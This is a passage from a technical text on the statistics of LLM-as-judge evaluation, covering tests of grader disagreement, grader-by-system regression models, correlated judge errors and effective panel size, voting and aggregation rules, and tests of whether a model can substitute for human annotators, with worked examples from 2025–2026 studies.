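In the previous section's table of 100 answers, grader A chose none 60 times, minor 25 times and severe 15 times, and grader B chose them 55, 30 and 15 times. The differences are 5, −5 and 0. The graders split between none and minor on 15 answers, between minor and severe on 10, and never between none and severe. The statistic is (10 × 25) ÷ (15 × 10) = 1.67. With 2 degrees of freedom, p is 0.43, which is not clear evidence that the graders use the scale differently. The test ignores the order of the verdicts, so a paired test on severity scores may better detect whether one grader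 is harsher.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) used this test to compare three models on the same 200 partial patient records. The models had to diagnose the patient, ask for more information or defer to a clinician.

| Models | Different choices | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.5% | 93.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.5% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra | 33.5% | 46.6 |

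Qwen disagreed more often with GPT than with Gemini, but the test statistic is larger for the Qwen and Gemini pair. This can happen because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The 200 records come from 50 patients, each shown at four levels of detail, so the published p-values are too small. All three differences remain significant even after dividing each statistic by four, the largest correction this repetition could require.

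### Repeating a comparison under another grader

A difference between graders matters most when it changes which system looks better. Im also compared agents with and without safeguards that review each change to the database. For GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, the write rule passed only the run without safeguards in 17 pairs of runs and only the run with them in 4. McNemar's test would give p = 0.007, but a permutation test on whole tasks gives 0.030, and Holm's correction for eight tests raises that to 0.24.

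The aggregate evidence of harm is therefore weak, but the transcripts revealed a defect in the safeguard. In one run, it read only the first 800 characters of each message, missed the order's status and blocked a valid change. The benchmark's check failed this run but the judge passed it, so a team that relied on the judge would have had no reason to look for the defect.

The simplest way to find such problems is to save the systems' answers and have a second grader score them. *PANINI-DR* (2026) did this for five research agents on 150 questions. Switching from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Terra changed one of the 750 verdicts, and the leader's margin grew from 24 questions to 25. The two graders come from the same company and may share errors, so a grader from another provider would be a harder test.

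Rankings can also stay similar when graders agree much less. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, three graders from different providers had pairwise kappas of about 0.75, and their rankings of 11 models correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. This is reassuring for broad comparisons, but a correlation of 0.96 still allows four pairs of adjacent models to swap places. *Omni-Persona* (2026) found that changing the grader affected absolute scores more than the main ranking, but that a ranking based on recall was more sensitive to the choice of grader.

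*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a much less stable result. Five judges graded the same 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers from nine systems, and the paper compares each judge's ranking of the systems with one based on human votes. Kendall's tau-b ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Luna ordered 15 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people, while the other two each ordered only two differently. Human votes measure preference, so this does not show that Luna's verdicts were less correct.

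Han and Kim also tested whether a conclusion is more trustworthy when two judges reach it. Human votes significantly favoured one system in 23 comparisons. Luna reached a significant conclusion in 14 of these, and seven of its conclusions matched the human votes. Requiring Haiku to agree removed six of Luna's seven errors, but left a conclusion in only eight of the 23 comparisons. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the human votes in 22 of the 23, and requiring both to agree changed nothing. A second judge therefore helps when the first is poor, but human labels are needed to tell whether the first is poor.

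Comparing only the p-values from two graders is a mistake. Suppose system X leads system Y by 4 points under grader A (p = 0.04) and by 3 points under grader B (p = 0.12). The result is significant under only one grader, but the two estimates are almost the same. To test whether the graders disagree about the gap between X and Y, we can calculate X's score minus Y's on each item under each grader, then run a paired test on the two sets of differences.

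### Models with grader and system terms

A regression model can answer the same question for many graders and systems at once. For pass/fail verdicts, a logistic regression has the form:

log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader + system + grader × system

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a pass to the chance of a fail. The grader term is the grader's leniency, and the system term is how well a system does on average across graders. The last term, the interaction, is how much a grader favours or penalises a particular system relative to the grader's usual leniency. If the same grader scores every system, leniency alone cannot reverse a ranking, but an interaction can.

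Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, provide a clear example. Five models answered 80 MT-Bench questions and also graded one another on a scale from 1 to 10. These are four of the 25 averages:

| System | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 5.99 |

Gemini leads by 2.69 points with Claude as judge and has no lead with Qwen as judge, so the interaction, which is the difference between the two leads, is 2.69 points. Zhu and colleagues consider Qwen's scores consistent with a preference for its own answers. But Qwen gave all five systems averages between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Three systems each came first with at least one of the five judges.

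Dubois and colleagues show how to fit such models to scores from 1 to 10. Their ordered logistic regression places each answer on a continuous scale and estimates the cut-points between adjacent scores, so the steps between scores need not be equal. In their simulated data, each of two automated graders seems to favour the system from its own family. However, including the interaction only slightly improves the model's predictions of data left out of the fit, and the uncertainty ranges for the key effects partly overlap, so they describe the evidence of self-preference as tentative.

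The same approach can include other causes of bias, such as answer length, and separate baselines for easy and hard items. It can also treat individual graders as members of two groups, people and language models, and estimate the average difference between them. With only three graders in each group, as in the simulated example, that estimate is uncertain. If every grader has scored every item, repeating the comparison with each grader's scores is easier to explain and often sufficient. A regression is more useful when verdicts are missing or different graders scored different items.

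Interactions on the log-odds scale can differ from interactions in percentage points. Suppose a lenient grader passes 98% of X's answers and 96% of Y's, while a strict one passes 70% and 53%. X's odds of passing are about twice Y's under both graders, so the model estimates almost no interaction, even though X leads by 2 points under the lenient grader and 17 under the strict one. Detecting X's lead would take far more items with the lenient grader.

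When the budget allows only one verdict per answer, Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges so each scores an equal share of every system's answers. They simulated rankings with five verdicts per question, using the average of all five judges as the reference. A single judge put the wrong system first in 51% of simulations, and rotation reduced this to 20%. Rotation balances the judges' individual biases, but any bias that all five share remains in both the rotated scores and the reference.

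## When graders agree because they make the same mistakes

Rotating graders or averaging their scores does not remove a bias that every grader shares, and the shared bias also raises agreement. Suppose half of a set of answers should pass, and two graders are each right on 80% of them. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of answers and have a Cohen's kappa of 0.36. If they are wrong on the same 20%, their kappa is 1. Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected if verdicts were unrelated to the answers. When both graders pass wrong answers because of their confident tone, the verdicts are related to the answers, so kappa treats the shared mistakes as real agreement.

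### A jury no better than its best judge

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can check chatbot replies to users with psychosis. They turned 16 case descriptions from the clinical literature into first-person messages and collected replies from four models, including GPT-4o. Two people without clinical training judged all 64 replies on seven yes-or-no criteria that clinicians had helped write, such as whether a reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. The two raters' kappa over the 448 judgments was 0.80, and they resolved their disagreements to produce a consensus.

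| Judge | Kappa with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.74 |

The gap between 0.75 and 0.74 is noise, since each value has a margin of error of at least 0.06. But a majority vote should have done clearly better than its best member, and it did not.

Reese and colleagues suggest that the two weaker judges held the jury back. They do not report how the judges' errors overlapped, but the judges' kappas allow a rough estimate. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, Gemini was wrong on about 12.5% of judgments, Qwen on 16% and Kimi on 22%. Two judges giving yes-or-no verdicts disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates and their kappa with each other are enough to estimate how often both are wrong.

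| Pair | Kappa with each other | Both wrong (estimate) | Both wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Qwen | 0.70 | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen and Kimi | 0.58 | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini and Kimi | 0.51 | 5.0% | 2.8% |

If these judges had made independent errors, their majority vote would have had a kappa of about 0.85. That figure hardly changes if only 30% of the correct verdicts are "yes". Shared errors therefore explain the jury's result better than weak judges do.

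The jury's kappa also varied by criterion, from 0.34 for embellishing a delusion to 0.97 for failing to refer the user to professional help. These values are imprecise, with only 64 replies per criterion, but the gap is large. The researchers single out one embellishment as a clear failure. A user believed that hostile forces wanted to steal their powers, and Llama advised them to create a protective barrier. An evaluator who gave such replies extra weight would rely more on the jury's least reliable verdicts.

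### The effective number of graders

For numeric scores, a grader's error is its score minus the correct one. Suppose n graders have equally variable errors, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. Then:

variance of the average error = variance of one grader's error × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

With independent graders, the variance would simply be divided by their number. The panel is therefore as precise as this many independent graders:

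effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

The bracketed term is the same design effect that applies to questions about one passage. Five graders with r = 0.6 count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent graders.

| Error correlation | 3 graders | 5 graders | 10 graders | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

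The effective number of graders never exceeds 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between graders' errors, no matter how many graders we add. The intraclass correlation doesn't reflect this limit, because it counts shared errors as real differences between items. The effective number also leaves out any offset that all graders share, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change r.

The correlation r in the formula is between the graders' errors, not their verdicts. Two excellent graders have highly correlated verdicts because both are usually right. Measuring r therefore requires trusted labels to identify each grader's errors.

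*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent judges. All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of these verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

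Using models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 within a company to 0.39 between companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, also found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

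Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report the same for newer models. This table shows three of their panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
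| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number was the most accurate, because its members were better. The effective number measures how much a panel gains from having several members, so it should not be used to choose between panels of different quality.

Wrong labels can inflate the correlation between judges' errors, because good judges will all be counted as wrong on the same mislabeled items. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels and found little effect, but they used small models that were wrong on more than a third of items. Leading models make far fewer errors, so wrong labels affect their correlation more. If 3% of labels were wrong and three judges with 8% apparent error rates were otherwise independent, their error correlation would still be about 0.36. The measured correlation of 0.56 is higher,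 but part of it may come from wrong labels.

Shared errors also affect significance tests. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one category of questions. In 28% of them, the difference between two systems was significant when the test pooled the votes but not when it used one observation per pair. As with repeated runs, the remedy is to combine the verdicts on each item before testing.

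### When a majority vote makes things worse

Voting can fail even when errors are independent, because it amplifies whatever most judges usually do. AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* that its judges accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. Suppose five independent judges each catch 25% of wrong answers and wrongly flag 4% of right ones:

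| An answer fails if flagged by | Wrong answers caught | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least three judges | 10% | under 0.1% |
| At least two | 37% | 1.5% |
| At least one | 76% | 18% |

The majority catches fewer wrong answers than a single judge would. AICET found that majority voting helped only slightly and proposed letting a minority of judges veto an answer. A veto makes sense if missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm, as in a safety test. It helps less when judges make the same mistakes. If all five always gave the same verdict, every row would show 25% and 4%.

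### Discounting judges that repeat one another

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A and B vote yes and C votes no. If the judges' errors are independent, the odds are 4 to 1 that yes is correct. If B always copies A, there are only two independent votes, one on each side, and the odds are even.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate such overlaps from the votes alone. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, their model for a given true label is:

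probability of a set of votes ∝ exp(sum of hⱼ × vote of j + sum of wⱼₖ × vote of j × vote of k)

Here hⱼ is judge j's tendency to vote yes, and the coupling wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together. The method first estimates each item's label from the votes, then estimates the tendencies and couplings, uses them to update the label estimates, and repeats. If the couplings are the same for both labels, the final decision is a weighted vote that can discount redundant judges. A more flexible version lets the couplings depend on the true label, but it needs more data.

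Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* gives the accuracy of this approach with ten judges:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | With couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a retrieved passage relevant? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The 9% to 14% improvement over weighted voting described in the post is a relative gain, equivalent to 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. This is still substantial, but neither the post nor the paper compares the panel with its best single judge, a comparison that juries failed in the studies above. The paper also gives an example in which assuming independence turns a 4% probability of yes into 97%. This shows that the error can be extreme, but two of the example's three judges are wrong more than 80% of the time, so it does not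 resemble a panel anyone would use.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, standard methods of weighting judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, and weights based on error correlations helped on one dataset and hurt on another. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose the best voting rule for a new dataset, and it chose simple majority voting for all eight datasets they tried.

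A method that uses only the judges' votes cannot detect a mistake they all make, because the votes look the same as a correct consensus. *CARE* (2026) models influences that may affect every judge, such as an answer's length or formality. Comparing the votes with trusted labels on a sample is a more direct check.

### Models that agree more than the examiners

It is harder to call a shared verdict a mistake when experts disagree about the right answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers to Thai bar-examination questions. Every grader saw the same question, model answer and official grading rules. A panel of three leading models agreed with one another more than the examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77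 compared with 0.36.

The whole difference comes from one of the three questions. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. On the remaining question, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a case the grading rules do not cover. Examiners B and C gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while examiner A gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near B and C's range, three fell in between, and one small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, scored close to A.

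The models may be applying the rubric consistently. The ten undisputed answers support this, though on those answers the models were only as consistent as the examiners. The models may instead share a bias towards rewarding a correct conclusion. The disputed answers fit this explanation, but they would also fit if B and C were right and the models recognised this. The rules don't cover the disputed point, so we can't tell from the data which of these last two explanations is correct.

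The sample is also tiny. The models' positions on the dispute come from three answers to one question, and the majority among the examiners is two against one. The 26 models' judgments are also not independent of each other. If each model independently had a one-in-three chance of siding with A, the probability that none would do so is about 0.003%, but it rises to 44% if the models amount to only two independent votes.

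High agreement among the models therefore shows that they fill this gap in the rules the same way, but other ways may also be reasonable. Akarajaradwong et al. also point out that choosing the judge that best matches the average examiner tends to select the majority view. The examiners had not discussed their standards before grading, so an explicit rule about missing citations might have raised their agreement too. Such a rule would matter to candidates because a pass requires about half marks.

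### Can a model stand in for a person?

Agreement between models cannot justify replacing people with them. The alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asks instead whether a model matches a group of people about as well as one of its members does. It needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one person. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. (For numeric scores, use the typical distance from their scores.)
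2. Find the model's advantage rate, which is the share of items on which it matches the others at least as well as the person does. Calculate the person's rate the same way. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's rate, because human labels cost more. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the model's rate is higher than what remains.
4. Repeat for every person, and correct the p-values with the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, a stricter relative of Benjamini–Hochberg for tests that depend on one another.
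5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that, on 100 items, the model matches the others better than person A on 12, A does better on 20, and they tie on 68. Ties count for both, so the model's advantage rate is 0.80 and A's is 0.88. With ε = 0.2, the uncorrected p-value is 0.018 in the model's favour, although A did better more often. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.36. The allowance ε therefore has to be fixed in advance, like a severity weight. To compare models, Calderon and colleagues recommend using a model's average advantage rate, which does not depend on ε.

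On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested, all now old, passed with some prompt. A pass means that the model is an acceptable substitute for a typical member of this group, given the allowance. The test can't show whether the group is right, because it judges the model only against the other people's labels.

The basic test can also miss rare, severe failures. Suppose three people agree on 100 answers, five of which are dangerous. A grader that approves every answer ties with each person on 95 answers and loses on five. With ε = 0.1, p is 0.012 against each person, so the grader passes the test even though it catches none of the dangerous answers. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, and measuring recall on the dangerous answers would reveal the problem.

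A simpler check is to replace one person with the model and recalculate agreement. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepSurvey* to validate their grader of AI-written literature surveys. For each pair of surveys, people chose the better one or called a tie. Fleiss' kappa was 0.658 for people alone, 0.640 with a model in place of one person, and 0.246 with random verdicts in that person's place.

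This is good evidence that the model's verdicts are far from random, but that is a weak standard. The small drop from 0.658 to 0.640 is weaker evidence that the model is as good as a person, because Yang and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. The size of a drop also depends on the size of the panel, because replacing one of k people changes only 2 ÷ k of the pairs of graders. The fall to 0.246 suggests a panel of about three, where two thirds of the pairs change. In a panel of ten, even random verdicts would lower kappa only to about 0.53.

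Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, turn the swap into a formal test. They repeatedly resample the items, draw several human labels for each, replace one at random with the model's, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement (1 − alpha) of more than 10%, with an adjustment for panel size. In *DeepSurvey*, disagreement measured with Fleiss' kappa rose about 5%, from 0.342 to 0.360. That is within the margin, but without an interval we cannot tell whether the model would pass.

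The test does not require the same people to label every item, so it suits crowdsourced data. In tests of 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best of five prompts for each combination. The higher figure is probably optimistic, since a model with five attempts is more likely to pass by luck.

Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the people. In the Thai examination, for example, replacing examiner A with almost any of the 26 models would probably raise the panel's agreement, because the model would agree with B and C. The swap would look like an improvement even if A's reading of the law were correct.

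These tests also replace only one person at a time. Five models could each pass and still share most of their errors. If they replaced five people and the models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the panel would be equivalent to about one and a half independent graders.
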